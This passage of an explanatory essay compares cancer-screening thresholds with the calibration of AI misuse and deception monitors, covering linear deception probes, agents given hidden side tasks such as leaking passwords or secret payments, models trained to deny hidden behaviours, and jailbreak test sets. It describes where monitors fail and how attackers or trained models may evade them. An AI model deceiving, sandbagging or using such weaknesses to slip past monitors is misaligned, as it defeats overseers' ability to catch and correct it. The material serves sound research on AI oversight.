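The Dutch program recalled less than a third as many women and found slightly more cancers per screen. Its false-alarm rate was 1.7% per screen. If the errors were independent, a woman screened five times in ten years would have roughly an 8% chance of a false recall, compared with 36% for an American woman on the same schedule.

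This doesn't prove that Dutch radiologists are better. They screen women from the age of 50, while American women often start at 40, when cancer is rarer. Most of the American screens took place a year after the previous one, and fewer new cancers appear in one year than in the two years between Dutch screens. The Netherlands also has two radiologists read every mammogram.

Van der Waal and colleagues also tested whether the Dutch threshold was well chosen. During their normal work, 21 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a sliding scale, so the researchers could calculate the effect of a stricter or looser threshold. If each radiologist flagged one more percentage point of mammograms, they would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or about one for every 34 extra flags. If each flagged one percentage point fewer, they would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000,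 or about one for every 15 flags avoided. By the reasoning in the previous section, the current threshold suits someone who thinks finding one more cancer is worth between about 14 and 33 false alarms.

Dutch radiologists used to recall fewer women for further tests. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* reports a recall rate of 1.2% for 1997–2006 and 2.8% for 2007–2016. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.6 cancers per 1,000 screens, while false recalls tripled from about 7 to 22 per 1,000. The move from film to digital mammography may explain part of the gain in detection. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* reports that UK researchers analyzed more than five million screening episodes and found that more cancers appeared between screens, either missed earlier or newly developed, where recall rates were lower.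 They proposed a minimum recall rate. A program with only a maximum could meet it by recalling too few women and missing more cancers.

### How programs learn what they missed

When radiologists clear a mammogram, no one does a biopsy to check, so screening programs follow the women they cleared, often through a cancer registry. They count the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. In the Dutch study, screening found 210 cancers and another 46 women received a diagnosis within two years, for a sensitivity of 82%.

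The count of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of misses. Some interval cancers grew so fast that they weren't visible at the screen, so no radiologist could have found them. Other cancers were visible but grew so slowly that they caused no symptoms before the next screen, so they are counted as detected then and not as missed earlier. The count also depends on the length of follow-up. The American benchmarks include a sensitivity of 87.4%, but Ho and colleagues, who used the same consortium's data, looked only one year ahead for cancers. A second year of follow-up would usually add misses and lower the sensitivity.

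Recalled women also need follow-up, because the assessment after recall can miss cancers too. *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening* followed recalled women in three countries for two years and found that the assessment had a sensitivity of about 98% in Denmark and Norway and 95% in Spain.

An operator of an AI monitor has the same problem. Reviewing every flag reveals the monitor's precision, but not how many dangerous conversations it missed. The operator can estimate the miss rate on real traffic only if someone later checks some of the unflagged conversations.

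Random checks take a lot of reviewing time when danger is rare. The example monitor in the first section left 989,906 conversations unflagged, five of them dangerous. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, which at ten minutes each takes about as long as reviewing all the flags. They would most likely find no dangerous conversations. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only a rate above about 3 in 10,000, which still allows nearly 300 misses. The sample would therefore be consistent with a detection rate as low as 24%, although the monitor's actual rate is 95%.

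Reviewers would find misses faster by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. They would still need to sample the rest at random, because a danger the monitor doesn't detect at all may get a very low score.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

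In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for higher-risk mammograms they could also display marks around suspicious areas after their own first look. They were told to recall women whose mammograms scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the AI was obviously wrong. The manufacturer had calibrated the program to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but only 7.2% received that score in the trial, since a threshold chosen on one population can flag a different share of another.

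| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test whether AI can safely clear women by itself. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from that of its marks. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country.

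The interval cancers took longer to count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, which they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging but no more certain.

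### Why detecting more cancers may not help

A fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one, is stronger evidence of benefit than a rise in the detection rate. An extra cancer found by screening might otherwise have been missed and become an interval cancer. But it might also have been found at the next screen, when treatment could have worked equally well, or it might never have caused harm. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, so if their number falls, the program is probably catching cancers that matter.

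The two measures differed widely in MASAI. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in that group overall. Randomization should have made the groups almost equally likely to have cancer, so apart from chance, the extra cases must correspond to cancers in the other group that had not yet been diagnosed. If later screens find those cancers, AI mainly led to earlier diagnosis, but if they are never found, AI added to *overdiagnosis*.

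Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have caused harm. The woman has cancer, so the result isn't a false positive, but she may have surgery or other treatment that she didn't need. The standard error rates don't count this harm because they only compare the test result with whether the disease is present, so an overdiagnosed cancer raises both sensitivity and precision. If all 65 surplus cancers in MASAI were harmless, leaving them out would lower sensitivity in the AI group to 77%, much closer to the 74% in the other group.

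Hernström and colleagues checked the types of cancer found for signs of overdiagnosis. Each group had only three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts. This is reassuring because low-grade cases are the most likely to be harmless. However, the AI group had nine more intermediate-grade cases, which the researchers accept could include some overdiagnosis, and 33 more invasive cancers of the lowest grade, which usually grow slowly. Doctors can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed because they normally treat every cancer they find. Researchers can only find out how many were by comparing the total number of cancers in each group over a long period.

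A misuse monitor can also make correct but useless findings. It might flag a user who asks for malware out of curiosity and would never run it. If reviewers label any such request as misuse, these flags count as correct, so a monitor could achieve high precision while preventing hardly any attacks.

### Readers who rarely see a cancer

Human reviewers also miss targets, and they tend to miss a larger share when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's team in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

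Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, then tested radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, where about 1% of cases had cancer even with these additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Prevalence wasn't the only difference, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment. However, one might expect them to take more care with patients they believed were real.

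The main cause seems to be a stricter threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that people who rarely see a target generally demand more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from other items changes little, so they move along the same ROC curve. A stricter threshold can be right when targets are rarer (see the previous section), but the readers adopt it without anyone deciding that the extra misses are acceptable.

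Feedback can change the direction of the shift. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories. When one category became rare and participants got no feedback, they began to put items in it that they would previously have left out. With feedback, they became stricter instead. In several search tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the shift but didn't reverse it. Reviewers of AI transcripts often have to judge ambiguous behavior and may seldom learn whether they were right. As deception becomes rarer, they could therefore start to call more harmless behavior deceptive, which is the opposite of what the mammography experiment would suggest.

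One remedy is to add known targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among L shapes, with a T present 10% of the time. Adding 50 displays with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, helped students find more of the other Ts without a significant increase in false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Known targets therefore help most when they resemble the real ones. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage to train screeners and measure how many threats they miss.

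Simply urging people to worry about misses works less well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) found that giving participants false feedback about missed cancers reduced misses but increased false alarms.

### What frequent false alarms do to reviewers

A monitor's false alarms make dangerous conversations rarer in the reviewers' queue, which may cause reviewers to miss more of them. Only 0.9% of the example monitor's flags are correct. If reviewers missed 30% of the dangerous conversations among those flags, as the radiologists did with cancers at a similar prevalence, they would wrongly clear about 28 of the 95 that the monitor caught. The monitor missed only five. A stricter threshold could then catch more dangerous conversations overall, if reviewers' accuracy improved enough to make up for the additional ones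 the monitor missed.

False alarms may also tire the people who review them. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to measuring the performance of medical imaging AI, describes an approved tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of the tool's flags are false, which can overload doctors and lead to unnecessary scans. In *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, specialists who examine video from a swallowed camera warn that false AI alerts tire readers. This warning is expert opinion, and neither source measures how many real cases tired readers miss.

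*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) offers limited evidence that skewed warnings affect judgment. In its experiment, 46 members of the public, rather than trained reviewers, diagnosed fictitious patients with help from an AI tool. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on the tool's advice when it had learned from data with too many cases of dengue fever.

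MASAI suggests that experienced readers can cope with many false flags, at least when the flags are informative. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose mammograms the AI had placed in its highest risk group, yet they found more cancers overall. Hernström and colleagues had shown them the risk scores partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, by making them more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of low-risk ones. An operator could similarly sort flagged transcripts into queues by risk and tell reviewers how often flags in each queue turn out to be correct.

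### From mammograms to AI transcripts

Operators can also borrow Evans and colleagues' method and add known dangerous transcripts to the review queue. This would measure the reviewers' miss rate and might reduce it. To test the monitor as well, they would have to add the transcripts before the monitor runs. The results would apply only to dangers similar to those added. The size of the effect could also differ, because the experiments above used images rather than long transcripts.

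The follow-up used in cancer screening is harder to copy for AI models. A missed tumor usually grows until it causes symptoms or a later screen finds it, and a registry records the diagnosis. A model's successful deception may never be discovered. A later review of the same transcript can also repeat the original mistake if the evidence isn't in the text. Operators can count the incidents they find, but this gives only a minimum for the number of misses.

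Tumors also don't adapt to the test. Van der Waal and colleagues found that the gain in detection leveled off at a recall rate of 2% to 3%, as it had in a Dutch study more than 25 years earlier, despite the change from film to digital images. Operators of AI monitors can't count on this stability. Users who want help with an attack can reword their requests until one gets through, and training a model against a monitor may teach it to avoid detection. Last month's measured miss rate may then understate this month's, so operators need to keep checking unflagged cases and include new attempts to evade the monitor.

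## Deception probes held to a 1% false positive rate

Researchers who build deception monitors can't estimate how much deception they miss outside experiments, because few such cases have been confirmed. Harmless text is easy to collect, so they use it to set a threshold with a fixed false positive rate, often 1%, and report how much staged deception the monitor catches at that threshold. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) took this approach, and several later studies have reused its probe.

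### Training a probe on instructions to lie

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The main training set paired examples that contained the same factual statement, such as one about blue whales, but had different instructions. One instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers supplied the statements instead of letting the model write them, and cut off the endings. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that without the ending it isn't clear whether the statement is true, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction.

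The researchers then fitted the probe's weights by logistic regression. They scored each response by averaging the probe's scores over the response's tokens. They trained another probe on a second dataset, in which the model played a character with an incentive to lie.

Researchers tested the deception probes on responses that Llama wrote itself. In one setting it concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The main probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the published detection rate as at least 96% with the threshold set to give 1% false positives on ordinary chat.

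For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge from the transcripts whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, although the researchers had put more work into improving the probes. Much of the deception in these tests was therefore visible in the text. The main reason to read activations is to detect deception that leaves no sign in the text, and these results don't show whether a probe can do that.

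### Which harmless cases the 1% refers to

The ordinary chat came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and replies unrelated to deception. Apollo Research found that the probe gave much lower scores to Alpaca replies than to honest responses in the deception tests. The probe may therefore partly detect text about deception instead of deception itself. If so, a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies will flag more than 1% of honest answers in situations where a model might lie.

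How much this matters depends on the traffic. Suppose the threshold flags 1% of ordinary chat and 20% (a number invented for illustration) of honest answers given when lying would be tempting.

| Share of harmless traffic where lying would be tempting | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 2% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 20% |

The Alpaca figure would be roughly accurate for a chatbot that mostly gives recipes and fixes spreadsheets, but wrong by a factor of 20 for an auditor questioning a model about its hidden goals.

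The choice of harmless cases can also change which probe looks better. The probe trained on roleplaying separated deceptive responses from honest ones well, but it didn't separate deceptive responses from Alpaca replies. If deceptive responses and Alpaca replies had the same distribution of scores, a threshold that flagged 1% of Alpaca replies would catch only 1% of deceptive responses. The same probe would look good if the threshold were set on honest responses from the deception tests.

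Apollo Research describes its probes as decent but imperfect. They sometimes flagged a model that was honestly confessing to an earlier deception, and at least once flagged an honest response for no apparent reason. In other cases the scores for individual tokens were reasonable but their average was wrong. A false alarm on a confession is particularly unhelpful because the operator would mistake the model's honesty for a new deception.

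Natarajan and colleagues found a similar error in a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. They told it to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly treated it as honest. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

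Honest responses from the deception tests would be a harder comparison set than Alpaca, but there are few of them. The released insider-trading data contain 80, too few to set a 1% threshold reliably, because a single false alarm changes the measured rate by 1.25 percentage points. With 10,000 Alpaca replies, a measured rate of 1% has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%, but that estimate applies only to text like Alpaca.

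### A correction to the detection rate

Cooney and colleagues at AISI repeated the original experiment and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Since detection fell, the corrected threshold was presumably higher, and the original one flagged more than 1% of harmless replies. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose a probe scores each reply by its average over tokens, but its designers set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Suppose also that 980 harmless replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and another 20 have 10 high-scoring tokens each. A threshold between the two levels then flags 0.1% of the tokens but 2% of the replies.

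The correction raised the miss rate from at most 4% to nearly 27%. To reproduce a false positive rate, other researchers need to know the harmless dataset, the unit of alarm and the exact method for setting the threshold.

### Probes and text monitors at the same false positive rate

A fixed false positive rate is most useful for comparing monitors on the same data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare probes with language models that read an agent's actions. The researchers, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, first built FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label them without guessing the model's beliefs.

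The researchers then tested the probes on agents with a hidden side task. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to pay back friends after a holiday, and secret instructions tell it to also send $5,000 to someone else. After every step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything it wasn't asked to do. They filled in the answer "no", then "yes", and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

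The table covers BashArena, a set of system administration tasks with side tasks such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. For these tasks, the added question was specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions gave too many false positives in long runs. The EFC probe combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The text monitors read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Each percentage is the share of steps flagged from the start of the side task onward, with each threshold set to give 1% false positives.

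| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The agent's own model as text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

On the Qwen agent, the probe and Claude Haiku had almost equal AUROCs (0.980 and 0.976), but at a 1% false positive rate the probe caught twice as many steps as Haiku.

Nemotron's result was 0% because it gave its maximum suspicion score to 1.03% of harmless steps, so no threshold could flag anything without exceeding the 1% limit. GPT-6.1 Sol, another text monitor, had the same problem with all three agents. Across them, 4.6% to 11.9% of harmless steps either got its maximum score or were blocked by its provider, which the researchers counted as a flag. A monitor with coarse scores can be useful at a 5% false positive rate even if it catches nothing at 1%.

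The ranking can even reverse when the allowed false positive rate changes. On SHADE-Arena, another set of tests, the best probe on Nemotron caught 46% of side-task steps at 1% false positives, while Claude Haiku had no usable threshold. At 5%, Claude Haiku caught 89% and the best probe 79%. Claude Haiku is therefore the better choice for this agent if a team's second check is cheap enough to allow 5% false alarms, unless the probe's lower running cost matters more.

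These rates are per step, not per run. An honest BashArena run by the Qwen agent has about 78 steps, so a 1% false positive rate produces an average of 0.8 false flags per run. But an operator needs only one correct flag to discover a side task, so the probe may catch a larger share of runs than of steps. The researchers counted every step after the start of the side task as dangerous, including steps that were harmless in themselves.

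### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

In the BashArena comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives. This makes the comparison fair, but it also guarantees the 1% false positive rate. An operator, however, has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic it will apply to.

Two of their other experiments come closer to that situation. The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of held-out honest examples from FIBS, then applied them to different kinds of text. In one experiment, a hint about the answer key led models to change some of their answers. The researchers then added a question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key, and filled in the reply "yes" themselves, which was false for the changed answers. On the larger models, the axial probe, a small transformer that reads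 activations across layers and tokens, caught between 53% and 97% of these false replies and flagged between 0% and 7% of honest answers. On the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers instead of the intended 5%.

The other experiment used questions on which Chinese models often repeat their government's position. The axial and EFC probes caught every deceptive answer from Kimi K3 without flagging any honest ones, while an average of six linear probes caught only 17%. Probes set to the same target false positive rate on the same calibration data can therefore have very different detection rates.

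Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, had earlier applied Apollo Research's method to two censored Qwen3 models. They set the threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 Alpaca replies and tested the probes on answers to 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The false answers came from the developer's own training, so the test avoids the artificiality of telling a model to lie. On the smaller model, the probe was about as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answers, and on the larger one it was less accurate. The probe had learned only from general instructions to be accurate or inaccurate, so some of what it learned carried over to political falsehoods.

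### Failures on other kinds of deception

The probes performed much worse on models trained to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One assumes that the user is a woman but claims to know nothing about the user's gender. They checked each model's written reasoning for evidence that it held the hidden belief, since a model that sincerely believes a false statement isn't lying. Then they trained Apollo Research's probe separately for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of Alpaca replies.

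Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's detection rate and the rate at which it correctly clears honest answers, so chance is 0.5. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on models that had only been instructed to lie and 0.52 on the trained models. A score of 0.52 means the probe flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers.

The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. With an AUROC of 0.75, some threshold always gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65, but the Alpaca threshold was in the wrong place for these conversations. Finding a better one would have required labeled answers from similar conversations, which operators may not have for a secret they don't know about.

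More varied training data may help. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their axial probe on seven of these models and an eighth of their own, and its median AUROC was 0.91. But at a 2% false positive rate, it caught a median of only 40% of the lies, ranging from 5% for a model that hid its mathematical ability to 94% for one that secretly promoted a cloud computing company. The 2% threshold was also set separately for each model from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. An auditor could collect such denials only by asking about goals that the model definitely lacks.

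As a different remedy, Natarajan and colleagues wrote training instructions for particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single set of instructions | 0.721 |
| Best targeted instructions for each dataset, chosen afterward | 0.797 |

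The last row is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose each probe. When they chose the probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it was again the best of the 16 probes in 45% of trials, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Choosing a probe this way still required labeled examples of the right kind of deception. On synthetic data where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types.

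On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest answers higher than lies. A targeted probe raised this to 0.697, which Natarajan and colleagues present as a large reduction in false positives. The AUROC alone can't show that, because a monitor with an AUROC of 0.697 could catch anywhere from none to about 70% of the lies at a 1% false positive rate.

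### The argument over fixing the false positive rate

The main advantage of fixing the false positive rate is that an operator can set the threshold using only harmless examples, without knowing how common deception is. As long as deception is rare, the false positive rate also roughly predicts the workload, so a team that can review one response in a thousand can set the rate at 0.1%. Fixing precision instead would require an estimate of how common deception is, and fixing the miss rate would require representative examples of deception.

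Researchers also value a common 1% false positive rate because it lets readers compare detection rates across papers without knowing how many deceptive examples each dataset contained. But this works only if the papers measure false positives on similar cases, and these studies often don't.

| Study | Unit of alarm | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | Response | Alpaca replies | 73% at 1% |
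| Hollinsworth and colleagues, BashArena | Step | Harmless steps in the same test | 66–92% at 1% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | Answer | The same model's honest denials | Median 40% at 2% |

The first two rows do not show which probe is better, because both the harmless comparison sets and the deception differ. The agents' harmless steps are a harder comparison set than Alpaca, since honest system administrators also edit firewall rules and handle passwords.

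A fixed rate also doesn't limit the number of false flags or the harm from each one. At 1%, the million conversations in the first section produce 9,999 false flags, and ten times the traffic produces ten times as many. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes two ways to use a lie detector while training a model. In one, flagged answers go to a more careful and expensive human or AI labeler, so a false positive wastes money. In the other, flagged answers receive a penalty, so a false positive penalizes the model for a truthful answer. A rate that is acceptable in the first system could be damaging in the second.

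The more serious objection is that the miss rate can change without warning. Apollo Research's probe missed about 27% of deceptive responses in its original tests, and it barely distinguished lies from honest answers on the models trained to keep a secret. The threshold flagged 1% of Alpaca replies in both cases, so an operator who monitored only the number of flags would have seen nothing unusual. The 1% rate can be used to estimate how much the monitor will bother its users, but it gives almost no information about how much deception the monitor misses.

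A 1% false positive rate shouldn't be treated as evidence of safety, but holding probes to a fixed rate still makes sense because reviewers' time is limited whatever the miss rate is. A report would be more informative if it gave separate false positive rates for ordinary traffic and for honest behavior in situations that might prompt deception, along with the detection rate for each kind of deception tested.

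Operators can also calibrate on their own traffic instead of Alpaca. For rare dangers they will need a false positive rate well below 1%, which takes a lot of data. At 0.01%, only one reply in a set of 10,000 harmless replies is above the threshold, which is too few to set the threshold accurately. A large service can collect millions of replies, but it can't check that all of them are harmless. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive and the monitor gives those replies the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 0.01% of all traffic will flag mainly deception. The false positive rate will then be lower than intended, but the monitor will miss more deception. At a target of 1%, the same amount of deception would hardly affect the threshold.

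## Google's cyber-misuse probes: a threshold set by weighting the errors

The deception studies fixed the false positive rate and accepted whatever miss rate resulted. Designers can instead weight each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as it processes a user's prompt. The work informed Google's deployment of such probes on the public version of Gemini.

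### The harmless requests and the attacks

Cyber misuse is hard to separate from legitimate work because defenders ask about the same techniques as attackers, and both ask for code. Google's researchers therefore measured false alarms separately on ordinary requests and on harmless security questions. They also used five kinds of attack.

| Test set | What it contains | Used to set the threshold |
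|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Short requests unrelated to security | Yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests padded with whole code repositories, on average to over 900,000 tokens | No |
| Hard benign questions | Security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | No |
| Hard benign conversations | Exchanges about security that never become malicious | No |
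| Short attacks | Malicious requests labeled by security experts | Yes |
| Long attacks | Malicious requests placed before, after or within a large amount of code | No |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that begin innocently and escalate | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered with published tricks for getting past safeguards | No |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | No |

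The ordinary prompts used to set the threshold had nothing to do with coding, while those in the final test were all coding requests. The researchers chose this mismatch to test the threshold on unfamiliar traffic.

The probe the researchers selected for further experiments scores a whole prompt. It passes each token's activation through a small network, takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. The researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, which served as the calibration set.

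### Weights of 50, 5 and 2

The weighted error combines three rates:

weighted error = (50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate + 2 × false-alarm rate on hard benign cases) / 57

The reported test errors fit this formula if each rate is the average over all the test sets of that kind. According to the paper's overview of its datasets, validation uses only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. An appendix also counts validation examples for other sets, such as jailbreaks, but lists none for hard benign cases. The weight of 2 therefore affects how the paper ranks finished monitors but apparently not how it sets their thresholds. With only two sets in validation, the rule is to minimize 50f + 5m, where f is the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and m is the miss rate on short attacks.

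Kramár and colleagues explain the weights by saying that "true negatives are very rare" and that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt. But true negatives are harmless requests that the monitor correctly passes, and they make up nearly all traffic. The explanation makes sense if they meant that attacks are very rare.

### What the weights imply about a miss

The paper describes weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times higher than misses. These weights apply to rates with very different denominators, so they don't imply that Google considers one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack.

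If 100 of a million requests are attacks, one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is about 10,000 harmless requests, while one percentage point of the miss rate is a single attack. The rule treats one point of false alarms as equal to ten points of misses, so it equates 10,000 false alarms with ten missed attacks, or 1,000 false alarms per miss.

The general result follows from the cost formulas in the section on HIV testing. With a prevalence of π, the expected loss per request is

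(1 − π) × f × C_FP + π × m × C_FN

Minimizing 50f + 5m minimizes this loss too if the coefficients of f and m are in the same proportion:

(1 − π) × C_FP / (π × C_FN) = 50/5 = 10

Rearranging gives the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − π) / (10π)

The last column of the table gives the same figure for a weighting of 50 to 1, which the researchers used in an earlier version.

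| Share of requests that are attacks | False alarms equal to one miss, 50 to 5 | False alarms equal to one miss, 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Under the 50-to-5 rule, one false alarm counts for more than one missed attack only if attacks make up more than one request in 11. At any realistic prevalence, a miss counts for far more than a false alarm. The large weight on the false-alarm rate mostly makes up for how rare attacks are.

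The weight of 2 on hard benign cases can be misread in the same way. Suppose security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic. Raising their false-alarm rate by one percentage point then affects about a hundredth as many people as the same increase on ordinary prompts, but it has a twenty-fifth of the weight. Each false alarm on a security question therefore counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt, although the researchers call occasional false alarms on hard cases acceptable. The two count equally when security questions are about 4% of harmless traffic.

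Youden's index, a well-known rule in medicine that dates from 1950, has the same property. It picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives the two error rates equal weight. Youden wrote that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this is true only when half the people tested have the disease. At a prevalence of 25%, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75%, one false alarm counts as much as three missed patients. Smits objects that a doctor's view of a missed lung cancer shouldn't depend on how common lung cancer is in the patient's group.

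The objection also applies to Google's rule. If a wave of attacks raised the prevalence from 0.01% to 0.1%, keeping the same threshold would mean treating each miss as equal to 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, even though each attack would be as harmful as before. An operator who still considered a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should then weight the two error rates about equally, which would lower the threshold.

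One advantage of the rule is that it needs no estimate of prevalence, which Kramár and colleagues don't report and a new service may not know. Even so, *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* advises designers of medical tests to check that their criteria don't imply an absurd trade-off between false alarms and misses. Whether it is absurd to accept 1,000 false alarms to avoid one miss depends on the attack and on the response to a flag. One of Kramár and colleagues' examples of an attack is a question about how to execute an SQL injection, a standard way of breaking into databases. Refusing 1,000 harmless users to stop that one question would be hard to defend, since textbooks explain the technique. Refusing as many to stop an intrusion into a hospital network might be reasonable, but the rule uses the same weight for both attacks.

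### Results under two weightings

In an earlier version of the work, the researchers gave misses a weight of 1. This led to fewer false alarms but extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. The table shows the selected type of probe under both weightings, alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor.

| Test set | Probe, 50 to 5 | Probe, 50 to 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
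| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Hard benign questions | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Hard benign conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
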